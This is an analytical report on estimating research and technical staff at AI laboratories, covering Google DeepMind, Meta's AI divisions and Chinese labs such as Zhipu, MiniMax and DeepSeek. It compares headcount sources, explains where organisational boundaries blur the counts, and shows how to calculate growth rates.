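Another break in the staff count may be coming. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change partly absorbs the laboratory into Google, while a Google spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. If the two do become less distinct, it will be harder to tell which staff to count as DeepMind's.

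### The count up to late 2026

| As-of date | Headcount | Source | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 5,600 | The Information | May be older than the page |
| August 2025 | 6,500 | LinkedIn, via Schons and colleagues | Former staff and false profiles |
| September 2025 | 5,600 | Woo | Probably the March figure again |
| Early 2026 | About 8,000 | MokaHR | No source given |
| March 2026 | 4,013 | Revelio Labs | Misses staff who list Google |
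| June 2026 | 7,000 | TrueUp | Very rounded |

The 5,600 figure is the most credible of these, but its date is unclear. *Google DeepMind* (Woo, 2025), a September update of The Information's chart, repeats both the figure and the comparison with two years earlier from the March version. Both versions can be right only if the unit's headcount was the same in March and September 2025, and also the same in March and September 2023. More likely, nobody updated the sentence. The Information's chart for OpenAI seems to have the same problem.

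Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) gives a headcount of 4,013 for March 2026, about 1,600 below the press figure from a year earlier. This count is too low, even though Revelio overcounts OpenAI and Anthropic. Many Google DeepMind employees, especially those who came from Brain, probably name Google as their employer, so a search for DeepMind would miss them.

TrueUp gives 7,000, which is also its figure for OpenAI in July. The database probably rounds to broad bands, although the two companies could be the same size.

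Google doesn't seem to have published a headcount for the division in 2026. If the division grew from 5,600 employees in March 2025 at 1.4× a year, it had about 10,000 in early December 2026. If growth slowed to 1.15×, it had about 7,100. Nolan reports that Google lost several of its best-known researchers over the summer, including chief scientist Jeff Dean and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold. These departures may matter a great deal for research, but they are too few to show which estimate is closer.

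A union drive in London could eventually produce a better headcount for part of the workforce. FutureSearch reports that about 300 staff support the drive and that the union might represent up to 1,000. According to Nolan, the two sides already disagree about which employees to include.

### Comparing a division with OpenAI

A headcount of 7,000 would include a larger share of research staff at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI, because OpenAI's total includes sales, legal and other support staff whose counterparts at Google mostly work outside the division. Comparing the two headcounts therefore understates Google's research effort relative to OpenAI's.

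Infrastructure staff bias the comparison in the same direction. Google has large teams for data centres, networks and its own TPU chips, but most of them work outside Google DeepMind, whereas OpenAI's headcount includes its infrastructure engineers and chip programme. This matters most for a count of technical staff, since few of these people would be research staff on a strict definition. The other gap that Epoch AI warns of, the omission of AI researchers elsewhere in Google, also biases the comparison in this direction.

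Since the Gemini app team joined, Google DeepMind's headcount has included people who build and run a consumer product. An analyst who counts everyone in the division as research staff will therefore overestimate that group by more than before the transfer.

Suppose a stand-alone company and a division have the same research staff and need the same support, but the division gets much of that support from its parent company.

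| | Stand-alone company | Division | Division after a product team joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Product engineering | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Infrastructure | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Sales, legal and administration | 1,500 | 200 | 200 |
| Headcount | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Research share | 30% | 75% | 50% |

The division's research effort equals the stand-alone company's both before and after the transfer, but the estimate based on headcount is 40% of the company's before the transfer and 60% afterwards.

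Comparing headcount growth at the two companies also tends to exaggerate how much faster OpenAI's research staff are growing, because OpenAI's headcount includes the salespeople it hires, while Google's salespeople are not counted in Google DeepMind's. Transfers into Google DeepMind, if not corrected for, have the opposite effect because they inflate its growth.

No recent public figure shows what share of the division's staff do research. In December 2017, before the product teams arrived, Hassabis said that more than 400 of DeepMind's roughly 700 staff had PhDs, but some people with PhDs do other work and some researchers don't have one. The labelling rules that Schons and colleagues tried in 2025 generally matched far more LinkedIn profiles at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI.

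Even so, Google DeepMind very probably has more research staff than OpenAI's core research team, which Mark Chen put at 500 in November 2025. The division had 5,600 employees, so it would have had fewer than 500 research staff only if less than 9% of its employees did research.

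## Meta: counting researchers through repeated reorganisations

Meta has reorganised its AI staff several times since 2023 and doesn't regularly publish their number.

### What the quarterly results show

Meta is publicly traded and reports its total headcount every quarter. Its third-quarter results, Meta (2025), gave a headcount of 78,450 for 30 September 2025. Its full-year results, Meta (2026), gave 78,865 for 31 December, and Meta (2026) gave 75,472 for 30 June 2026. These figures are exact and dated, and no recent figure for OpenAI is both. But they cover all employees, including those in advertising sales and content moderation policy. Meta breaks down its revenue and profit into two segments, one for its apps and one for virtual and augmented reality, so it gives no separate figures for AI.

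Press figures can be out of date even for a company that reports this often. Fortune (2025) reported on 23 October 2025 that Meta had 76,000 employees, which was about right for June. Meta published the September figure six days later.

Layoffs make the official total harder to interpret. Meta's headcount for June 2026 still included about 8,000 people affected by its May job cuts, most of whom were due to drop out of the count by the end of September. Meta reported a 1% fall over the year, but excluding those 8,000 people would have left about 67,500, a fall of about 11%. The quarterly totals will therefore make the May cut look as if it happened in the summer. Smaller cuts may not show up at all. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, yet its total headcount rose by 415 between September and December.

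Meta's spending is no better a guide to how many researchers it employs. Research and development expense was $21.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, while headcount fell slightly. As at Anthropic, this expense covers far more than researchers' pay, and at Meta it presumably also includes work on headsets and Instagram. Share-based pay rose 58% over the same period. CFO Dive reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, attributed faster growth in pay in the third quarter of 2025 to technical hires, particularly in AI. This is evidence that Meta was hiring highly paid people, but it doesn't show how many.

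LinkedIn profiles are an alternative, but many employees probably list Meta rather than the unit they work in. Meta is also too large for the vendor data that Schons and colleagues used.

### From FAIR to Superintelligence Labs

Meta set up its research laboratory, FAIR (originally Facebook AI Research, now Fundamental AI Research), in 2013. In 2023 the company created a separate product group for generative AI, which took over its Llama language models. From then on, a count of FAIR alone would have missed many of the people who trained Meta's main models. Adding the product group would have brought in people who only built features. Meta's quarterly results don't give the size of either group, so a staff series that starts before 2025 needs separate press figures for each, ideally for the same date.

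Meta combined its AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, after Llama 4 was poorly received. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, became Meta's chief AI officer as part of a $14.3 billion investment in his company. By October the division had four teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025). FAIR did research, two other teams handled products and infrastructure, and a small team called TBD Lab built Meta's leading models.

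The only available estimate of TBD Lab's size comes from Parameter, a minor news site, which describes it as "several dozen researchers and engineers". That could mean 40 people or 100. The description is consistent with Meta's recruitment that year. CFO Dive, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers before it froze hiring in the AI division in August. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that many of the highly paid recruits went to TBD Lab.

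On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the other three teams. Capoot's *Meta cuts 600 jobs from artificial intelligence unit* puts Superintelligence Labs at just under 3,000 people after the cuts, which implies about 3,600 before them and a loss of 17%. Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push* gives "nearly 3,000" but doesn't make clear whether that includes the 600. If it does, the division lost 20% of its staff and had about 2,400 left. Capoot's figure is preferable because it is explicitly a count after the cuts.

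It is unclear how many of the 600 were researchers, because Meta doesn't seem to have published how many jobs each of the three teams lost. Some may have stayed at the company, since AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reports that Meta encouraged them to apply for its other vacancies.

### The 2026 reorganisation

In May 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Another 7,000 were to change roles as part of its move towards AI, according to an unnamed source in NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put Meta's workforce at 78,000, so the layoffs and role changes together affected nearly a fifth of the company.

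*Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit had 6,500 people a month later. Many of them are probably among the 7,000 who changed roles, so adding the two figures would count people twice. The unit seems to be separate from Superintelligence Labs and was more than twice as large as that division was after the October cuts.

The name "Applied AI" is a poor guide to what its staff do. Stan describes engineers drafted into the unit to label data, and *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) also reports that Meta forced engineers into this work before the layoffs. Like xAI's graders, people who label data all day aren't research staff. But a drafted engineer may keep the same job title and probably won't mention the labelling on LinkedIn, so a search of profiles wouldn't detect the change.

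Meta also considered cuts that it never made. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) describes a plan to lay off thousands more people. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that some teams would have shrunk by up to 60%, but that Meta cancelled the second wave of layoffs because its AI agents had not performed well enough. An analyst who subtracted the reported cuts from Meta's headcount would have undercounted its staff by thousands.

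Tronco (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* that by September Meta was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like to manage teams again. If they accept, a count based on job titles may show fewer engineers even though nobody has left.

| As-of date | Group | Reported count | Source | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | New AI recruits | More than 50 | CFO Dive | Hires, not the size of a team |
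| October 2025 | TBD Lab | Several dozen | Parameter | Vague, from a weak source |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence Labs | Just under 3,000 | Capoot | Includes product and infrastructure staff |
| October 2025 | AI jobs cut | About 600 | Bloomberg | No split by team |
| May 2026 | Staff changing roles | 7,000 | NPR | One unnamed source |
| June 2026 | Applied AI unit | 6,500 | Stan | Includes engineers who label data |

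No reliable figure for Superintelligence Labs or TBD Lab seems to have appeared in 2026. The division could have grown through hiring or lost people in May, so using the earlier figure of 3,000 for December 2026 would be a guess.

### One date under three boundaries

The best date for a worked example is 22 October 2025, just after the cuts, because figures are available for both the core model team and the division around it. The core team, TBD Lab, had "several dozen" people, which we take to mean 40 to 100. The whole division, Superintelligence Labs, had about 3,000.

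The third boundary takes in all AI staff in the company, including those who build the systems that rank posts and choose advertisements. Meta doesn't report this number, so it has to come from an assumption about everyone outside the division:

all AI staff = 3,000 + AI share elsewhere × (78,450 − 3,000)

If 5% of the other 75,450 employees worked mainly on AI, Meta's AI staff would total about 6,800. At 10% the total would be about 10,500, and at 20% about 18,100. These percentages are invented. The only firm limits are the 3,000 people in the division and the company's headcount.

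| Boundary | People | Share of Meta's headcount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core model team | 40–100 | About 0.1% | Press description |
| Superintelligence division | About 3,000 | 4% | Press figure |
| All AI staff | 6,800–18,100 | 9–23% | Assumed share of other staff |

The highest number is about 450 times the lowest, and none is a count of research staff. TBD Lab probably has the closest mix of people, but it leaves out FAIR, where people also develop new methods. The division includes FAIR, but also many people who build products and infrastructure. If a quarter to a half of the division did research, which is a guess, it would have had 750 to 1,500 research staff.

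The core team is the right group to count when estimating how few people can build a leading model, provided the count dates from when the model was built. Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) calls its first frontier model, in the third quarter of 2026. The description of TBD Lab dates from almost a year earlier, so it can't establish how many people built Muse Wonder. Even a current count would leave out the infrastructure engineers and data workers the core team relies on.

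The whole division is the most suitable of the three boundaries for comparisons with OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It is also the best starting point for studying research effort, though such a study would still need to estimate the research share. Epoch AI also prefers this boundary for companies with other lines of business. It suited Meta reasonably well in October 2025 but suits it less well now that thousands of people do AI work in another unit.

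A count of all AI staff is the right count for estimating how much of Meta's workforce depends on AI, or how many AI specialists the company takes from the labour market. It is a poor measure of frontier research because most of the people it adds to narrower counts work on advertising, recommendations and other products.

### Transfers that look like hiring or dismissal

Every reorganisation moves people across at least one of these boundaries. The table shows how four invented events would change each count.

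| Event | Core team | Division | All AI staff | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 researchers join the core team from rivals | +50 | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| 50 FAIR researchers move to the core team | +50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The division cuts 600 jobs, and 200 of those people find AI work elsewhere in Meta | 0 | −600 | −400 | −400 |
| 1,000 app engineers move to an AI unit outside the division | 0 | 0 | +1,000 | 0 |

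An analyst who saw only the core team's headcount couldn't tell the first event from the second, although only the first gives Meta more researchers. In the third event, the fall in the division's headcount overstates the number of people who left the company by half.

The real transfers of 2026 were much larger. Suppose an analyst takes 3,000 as the size of Meta's AI division in October 2025, then adds the 6,500 people in Applied AI for June 2026. If Superintelligence Labs stayed the same size, the total would be 9,500, an apparent increase of 3.2× in eight months. But Meta's headcount fell over roughly the same period, and most of the 6,500 presumably already worked there. Google Brain's staff caused the same kind of break in DeepMind's series, but this one is harder to correct because nobody outside Meta knows how many of the people who moved were already doing AI work.

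Individual transfers also change a division's headcount. Five days after the October cuts, Vishal Shah, who had led Meta's work on virtual worlds for four years, moved to Superintelligence Labs to run AI products, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025). The division gained an employee, but Shah wasn't a new hire and his new job wasn't research.

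### Why famous recruits say little about total labour

Meta's recruitment in the summer of 2025 attracted a lot of attention, partly because of the pay it offered. The roughly 50 recruits made up only about 1.4% of the 3,600 people in the division before October, when Meta cut about 600 jobs, a sixth of the total. Someone who followed only the hiring news would have wrongly concluded that Meta's AI workforce was growing fast.

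The recruits may still have contributed far more than their share of the headcount. If each contributed as much as ten ordinary employees, 50 of them would add the equivalent of 500 people, or 14% of the division. But the factor of ten is arbitrary, and studies that measure research effort by headcount weight everyone equally.

News of this kind also covers a very selective sample, because journalists rarely report the arrival or departure of a junior researcher. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*, reports that Meta recruited three founders of an AI security startup in June 2026 to help test its safety measures. Luke Metz joined from OpenAI in late August, and about two weeks later news came that Andrew Tulloch, another well-known researcher, was leaving. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, adds that Tulloch had put off his departure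 until Meta launched its Muse models. In a headcount, Metz's arrival and Tulloch's departure cancel out.

Many of these moves also leave the total number of researchers at frontier laboratories unchanged. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab and returned earlier in 2026, before he joined Meta. Each move added one person to a laboratory and took one from another, so an analyst who adds up announced hires without subtracting departures would count Metz three times.

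## Chinese laboratories: prospectuses, author lists and press reports

Two Chinese laboratories, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and MiniMax, have disclosed how many of their employees work in research and development, a figure missing from press coverage of Anthropic's prospectus. Both had to file a prospectus before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek publishes no staff count, but it names the people who worked on its models. The AI teams inside ByteDance and Alibaba are harder to count than the staff of these three laboratories.

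### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu (Z.ai) began at Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives 981 permanent employees on 30 June 2026 and 883 a year earlier. According to Zhitong Finance's report on the prospectus, 74% of staff worked in research and development in June 2025. That is about 650 of the 883.

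MiniMax, founded in Shanghai in early 2022, makes language and video models and the companion app Talkie. Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports, based on the prospectus, that the company had 385 employees in September 2025, that their average age was 29, and that nearly 74% of them worked in research and development.

| Company | As-of date | Employees | In research and development |
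|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 30 June 2025 | 883 | About 650 (74%) |
| Zhipu | 30 June 2026 | 981 | Not given |
| MiniMax | September 2025 | 385 | About 284 (nearly 74%) |

The staff section of Zhipu's 2026 announcement does not break down employees by function. If the share in research and development has stayed constant, about 725 of the 981 employees work in it. MiniMax's figures are more than a year old and may be out of date, since the company has since raised money to expand.

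Zhipu counts only permanent employees, so its figure excludes interns and contractors. This measure would understate the size of a laboratory that relies heavily on doctoral students.

Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) reports that Zhipu shrank from about 1,000 employees to about 800 by mid-2025, after DeepSeek's success hurt its business. The filing's figure of 883 is about 10% higher, perhaps because Caixin's count came from a different date or left some staff out. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) also gives the figures of 1,000 and 800, but it adds no independent support because they appear in a timeline that is labelled as AI-generated and puts the share listing in January 2025 instead of January 2026.

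If the starting figure of 1,000 is roughly right, Zhipu, with 981 employees in June 2026, was only back to about the size it had been at the beginning of 2025. An analyst with only the two official figures would see 11% growth and miss the earlier cut.

### What "research and development" includes

Reports on the two prospectuses give the percentages without defining them, but other parts of the companies' filings suggest that product engineers are included. MiniMax says that two of its subsidiaries, Shanghai Jizhi and Beijing Jizhi, research and develop "foundation models and products". Its other main subsidiaries operate the products and the platform for outside developers. An engineer who builds a feature for Talkie would therefore fit best in Shanghai Jizhi or Beijing Jizhi.

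MiniMax plans to spend 70% of the money from its share sale on foundation model research and 20% on developing and expanding products, according to a copy of the prospectus hosted by saranormous. Splitting the 284 people in the same proportion would put about 220 of them on models. But training models takes far more computing power than building an app, so the model budget probably pays for fewer people per dollar than the product budget, and 220 is likely too high.

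In its announcement, Zhipu describes code generation, bug fixing and writing tests as part of its daily research and development, and reports that AI now does most of this work. Since these are ordinary software engineering tasks, its research and development category probably covers engineers of all kinds.

Both figures are therefore closer to counts of technical staff than of research staff. If half of the people in the category did research, the same guess used in the earlier illustration for Anthropic, Zhipu would have had about 325 research staff in June 2025 and MiniMax about 140 that September.

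Technical staff make up a larger share of staff at these companies than at Anthropic, where they made up 56% in 2026. One likely reason is that the Chinese companies have less to sell. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Checking the numbers against pay

Zhipu's accounts provide a rough test of the 74%. Research and development cost the company 1,595 million yuan in the first half of 2025, and Caixin Global reports that 1,150 million of this went on computing services. That left about 445 million for everything else, including the pay of research and development staff. Zhipu's total pay was 500 million yuan, so these staff can't have received more than 89% of it. If they received 74%, or 370 million, 75 million would remain for data, equipment and other costs, which is a plausible amount. The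 press reports on Anthropic's filing don't allow the same subtraction.

Total pay would be a poor guide to staff growth at Zhipu. It fell by 3.5% in the year to the first half of 2026, although the company had 11% more employees at the end of that period. Excluding share-based pay, which nearly halved from 159 million yuan to 86 million, pay rose by 16%.

Using American salaries to estimate a Chinese laboratory's headcount from its payroll would give a number that is far too low. Zhipu's staff pay, excluding shares, came to about 396 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or roughly 67,000 yuan ($10,000) per employee per month. Anthropic's equivalent figure in the third quarter was about $38,000. Dividing Zhipu's pay by Anthropic's average would give a headcount of about 260 instead of 981.

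The gap is smaller for researchers in similar jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts pay for junior researchers at DeepSeek at about 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, with 14 monthly payments a year. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Estimating staff from spending therefore requires local pay data, preferably for the same mix of jobs.

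### DeepSeek's author lists

DeepSeek's technical reports on its models list many authors. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, collected the names of 223 people from five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and early 2025. Two of the papers sort authors by the kind of work they did.

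| Paper | Date | Authors | Research and engineering | Data annotation | Business and compliance | Two roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 156 | 105 | 31 | 18 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 39 | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 | 148 | 30 | 17 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 200 | – | – | – | – |

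The two people with two roles both did research and engineering as one of them. With them included, V2 has 107 research and engineering authors and V3 has 150.

Even counting names takes some care. R1's PDF has 194 different authors, while its online listing has 197 entries, two of them duplicates. Zegart and Johnston give the combined total as 200 in one place and 201 in another, but the differences they describe imply 199. A larger problem is that a paper can list the contributors to one project rather than the whole company's researchers. The paper on the coding model names only 39 people, a month after V2 named 156.

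Every author list leaves out some staff. The first paper named 53 people in business, compliance, data annotation and design without making them authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers. The lists also omit employees who arrive after the work is finished and many of those who run the company's app, offices or accounts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how employees across the company voluntarily sent in records of their work with the model, which DeepSeek used to build training tasks. Sending in records presumably doesn't make someone an author.

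The lists also include people who no longer work at the laboratory. DeepSeek's recent reports mark them with an asterisk. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) marks six of the first 94 names under research and engineering, or about 6%. One of the six is Chong Ruan, who is among the 31 people Zegart and Johnston call the "Key Team" because they were authors of all five papers in the study.

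Interns are harder to remove from the count, because the asterisk marks only people who have left. An intern who is still at the laboratory is listed in the same way as a permanent employee. In Zegart and Johnston's data, 22 people appear on only one paper. Some may have been interns, but others were probably new employees or narrow specialists.

Affiliations listed in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers, are too unreliable to show which authors were employees. Zegart and Johnston found OpenAlex profiles for 211 of the authors, but many of these profiles probably belong to other people with the same names. The affiliations include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and Zero to Three, an American charity for infants. Zegart and Johnston also place Peiyi Wang, Bingxuan Wang and Ruiqi Ge among those who went to the United States and stayed, but Liu and colleagues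 list all three eight months later with no sign that they had left DeepSeek. These errors don't affect the count of 223, which comes from the papers themselves.

### A lower and an upper estimate

V3's author list is the best starting point for estimating DeepSeek's technical staff, because it is the more recent of the two lists in the study that sort people by role. A low estimate starts with its 150 research and engineering authors and subtracts those who had probably left or were interns. A high estimate starts with everyone named on any of the five papers, subtracts only the 47 people V3 lists solely under annotation, business or compliance, and adds an allowance for technical staff the papers never named.

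| Step | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Names at the start | 150 | 223 |
| Without annotation, business and compliance | 150 | 176 |
| Without people who had left (6%) | 140 | 176 |
| Without interns (assumed to be 10% of the original 150) | 125 | 176 |
| With missing staff added (assumed to be 15% of the true total) | 125 | 207 |

DeepSeek therefore had between 125 and about 210 technical staff around the end of 2024. The 6% comes from a list published a year later, and the allowances for interns and missing staff are guesses.

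The number of research staff would be lower, because DeepSeek builds much of its own infrastructure, including a file system called Fire-Flyer, and its label covers both the people who build it and those who design models. R1's list instead identifies 18 "core contributors", but they are the people who mattered most to one project, which doesn't establish who did research.

The company has since grown. In an update to the study, the Hoover Institution (2026) added the papers for V3.2 and V4 (released in April 2026) and found 356 authors across seven papers, 133 more than before, despite using a stricter rule for inclusion. The 356 is a running total rather than a headcount, so it includes everyone who has left since January 2024, as well as annotators and business staff.

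V3 still allows a rough estimate for April 2026. Its research and engineering authors made up 67% of the names collected by early 2025. If a single author list still covered 67% of the running total, it would have about 240 such authors, or 200 after the same deductions for departures and interns. The upper method gives about 360. The 67% is probably too high for 2026 because the running total includes more former staff each year, although the stricter rule would have kept some of them out.

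*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* came out in September 2026 and still marks people who have left, so counting the research and engineering names in it would improve on this range. No public press figure for DeepSeek seems to give both a date and a clear account of who is included.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot

Seed develops AI models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Qwen does the same at Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud company. As with Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division, neither team has an official headcount. ByteDance is privately owned and doesn't publish regular accounts, while Alibaba's reported headcount covers the whole group. No dated headcount with a clear source seems to be available for either team.

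Author lists give at best a minimum staff count. The references in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) include a 2025 paper on Seed-Prover 1.5, a ByteDance system that proves mathematical theorems, with 22 authors. Seed also makes language, image and video models, so this count is almost no help in estimating its size. One author, "H. Xin", may be the Huajian Xin in R1's online listing. Adding up author lists from several laboratories could therefore double-count people who moved between them.

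A long report on a main model, such as Qwen3, would be more useful. Its author list would still need the corrections used for DeepSeek, plus one for work shared between divisions of a large company. A model team can borrow engineers from the cloud or advertising business, who may be listed as authors without belonging to the team. People who run the data centres or the chatbot may work in another division and not be listed.

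Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is a private company, so the boundary is simpler but there is no prospectus. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 99 authors in its citation of Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2. The citation was almost certainly cut off, because the names are in alphabetical order and stop at "H. Wang", with no one called Wu, Xu, Yang, Zhang, Zhao or Zhu.

An earlier Moonshot paper in the same references, on a training method called Muon, gives a rough idea of how many names are missing. It has 28 authors, 13 of whom would come before the cut. If the K2 list has a similar mix of surnames, the 99 names are 46% of a full list of about 210. With a sample of only 28, the total could easily be anywhere from 150 to 340. Counting the names in the K2 report would give the exact number of contributors, but nothing here shows how many were researchers, interns or former staff.

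### Why LinkedIn works badly for China

Searching LinkedIn, the natural next step for an American laboratory, is less useful for a Chinese one. LinkedIn closed its Chinese edition in 2021 and shut down InCareer, the jobs app that replaced it, in 2023. People who work in China now have little reason to keep a profile unless they studied abroad, deal with foreign customers or want a job overseas.

Low coverage makes the profile method described earlier very sensitive to errors in the coverage estimate, and nobody is likely to know a secretive company's coverage to within five percentage points. Suppose an analyst finds 100 genuine researchers from one laboratory on LinkedIn. The laboratory has about 118 researchers if coverage is 85%, and 125 if it is 80%. At a Chinese laboratory with 15% coverage, the same 100 profiles would imply about 667 researchers, but the total would be 1,000 if coverage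 were 10% and 500 if it were 20%.

The staff who have LinkedIn profiles are also unlikely to be typical. The Hoover Institution's update found that 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Some of those records probably belong to the wrong people, but if the proportion is roughly right, a LinkedIn search would miss a large part of the company and over-represent people who had returned from abroad.

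Analysts can turn to Chinese sources instead, though each answers a somewhat different question:

- BOSS Zhipin is a recruitment site where employers advertise jobs, usually with a pay range. Whitfill and Wu used it as one of their sources for wages, but took DeepSeek's headcount from PitchBook. The advertisements have the same limits as vacancies elsewhere. The site also shows a size band for each company, but a band such as 100 to 499 employees is too wide to measure growth.
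- Maimai, a professional network, is the closest Chinese equivalent to LinkedIn. Its profiles would need the same checks.
- Company registration records can include the number of employees for whom a company pays social insurance. This is closer to a real headcount, but it covers one legal entity at a time, like DeepMind's British accounts, and companies can choose not to make it public.

A commercial database such as PitchBook doesn't avoid the problem if it relies on LinkedIn profiles for Chinese companies.

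### Which counts can be compared

The confidence column refers to how well each number measures what the definition describes.

| Laboratory | Count | Date | Source | Definition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 883 | 30 June 2025 | Z.ai | Permanent employees | High |
| Zhipu | About 650 | June 2025 | Zhitong Finance | Research and development employees | Medium to high |
| Zhipu | 981 | 30 June 2026 | Z.ai | Permanent employees | High |
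| MiniMax | 385 | September 2025 | Deep News | All employees | Medium to high |
| MiniMax | About 284 | September 2025 | Deep News | Research and development employees | Medium to high |
| DeepSeek | 150 | December 2024 | Zegart and Johnston | Research and engineering authors of V3 | High |
| DeepSeek | 125–210 | End of 2024 | Estimate from author lists | Technical staff | Medium to low |
| DeepSeek | 356 | April 2026 | Hoover Institution | Everyone named in seven papers | High |
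| DeepSeek | 200–360 | April 2026 | Estimate from author lists | Technical staff | Low |
| Moonshot | At least 99 | 2025 | *DeepSeek-V4* | Authors of Kimi K2 | High as a minimum |
| ByteDance Seed | – | – | – | No reliable figure | – |
| Alibaba Qwen | – | – | – | No reliable figure | – |

The total headcounts for Zhipu and MiniMax are comparable with those for OpenAI and Anthropic, since all four are separate companies with their own sales and administrative staff. A comparison with Google DeepMind would be misleading, because its parent company does much of its sales and administrative work.

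Research and development staff at Zhipu and MiniMax are best compared with Anthropic's technical staff. The two Chinese companies together had about 930 such staff in mid-to-late 2025. If Anthropic grew steadily, it had about 1,970 employees that September, of whom 1,100 to 1,200 (56% to 61%) would be technical staff. That is only 20% to 30% more than the two companies combined, yet Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much as they did on computing in 2025. Staff counts alone would therefore greatly understate the difference in the laboratories' resources.

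The same comparison can include DeepSeek's estimated technical staff, with a wide margin of error, but not raw author counts. OpenAI's report on its o1 model, also from December 2024, has 265 authors by Zegart and Johnston's count, about a third more than the 197 for V3. That ratio understates the difference in size between the companies, because OpenAI had about 1,750 employees at the time, assuming steady growth, and most of them weren't listed.

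None of the Chinese figures is comparable to Mark Chen's figure of 500 for OpenAI's core research team. Zhipu's 650 probably includes many engineers of the kind that Chen's figure leaves out, so it is not evidence that Zhipu had more researchers than OpenAI.

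## How fast research staff are growing

An inaccurate headcount can still give an accurate growth rate. If a database overstates a company's staff by the same 50% each year, the error cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. At most laboratories, though, the size of the error changes over time, and the dates of the counts are also uncertain.

### From two counts to a growth factor

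With two dated counts, the growth factor is:

growth factor = (later count ÷ earlier count)^(1 ÷ years between them)

OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and about 4,500 in March 2026, 2.33 years later. Headcount grew 5.84-fold over that period, or an average of about 2.13-fold per year (5.84^(1 ÷ 2.33)).

Economists often use a logarithmic rate instead, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio, divided by the number of years. For OpenAI it is 0.76, which means growth of 113% a year but is easy to misread as 76%. Doubling every year corresponds to a logarithmic rate of 0.69 and tripling to 1.10.

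Suppose each count may be too high or too low by a factor of 1.2. In the worst case, one is too high and the other too low, so their ratio is off by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The formula spreads this error over the whole interval, so the annual growth factor is less affected when the counts are further apart in time.

| Years between counts | Worst-case error in the growth factor | Estimates possible if true growth is 2× |
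|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.07 | 0.96× to 4.15× |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.39× to 2.88× |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.67× to 2.40× |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.83× to 2.19× |

The errors will usually partly cancel. If they are unrelated and 1.2 is a typical error rather than a maximum, the estimated annual growth factor will typically be off by a factor of about 1.29 when measured over one year and 1.07 when measured over four.

Short intervals are therefore risky, but analysts sometimes need them to estimate a current figure. Epoch AI calculates revenue per employee for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its revenue figures are more recent than its staff counts, so it assumes that staff numbers kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. If the earlier count behind that rate were too low by a factor of 1.2 and the later one too high by the same factor, projecting the rate another six months could give a headcount 1.73 times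 too high. The method is much safer for filling a gap of a month or two.

An error in a date has a similar effect. If OpenAI had 4,500 employees in July 2026 instead of March, its growth factor since November 2023 would be 1.94× instead of 2.13×.

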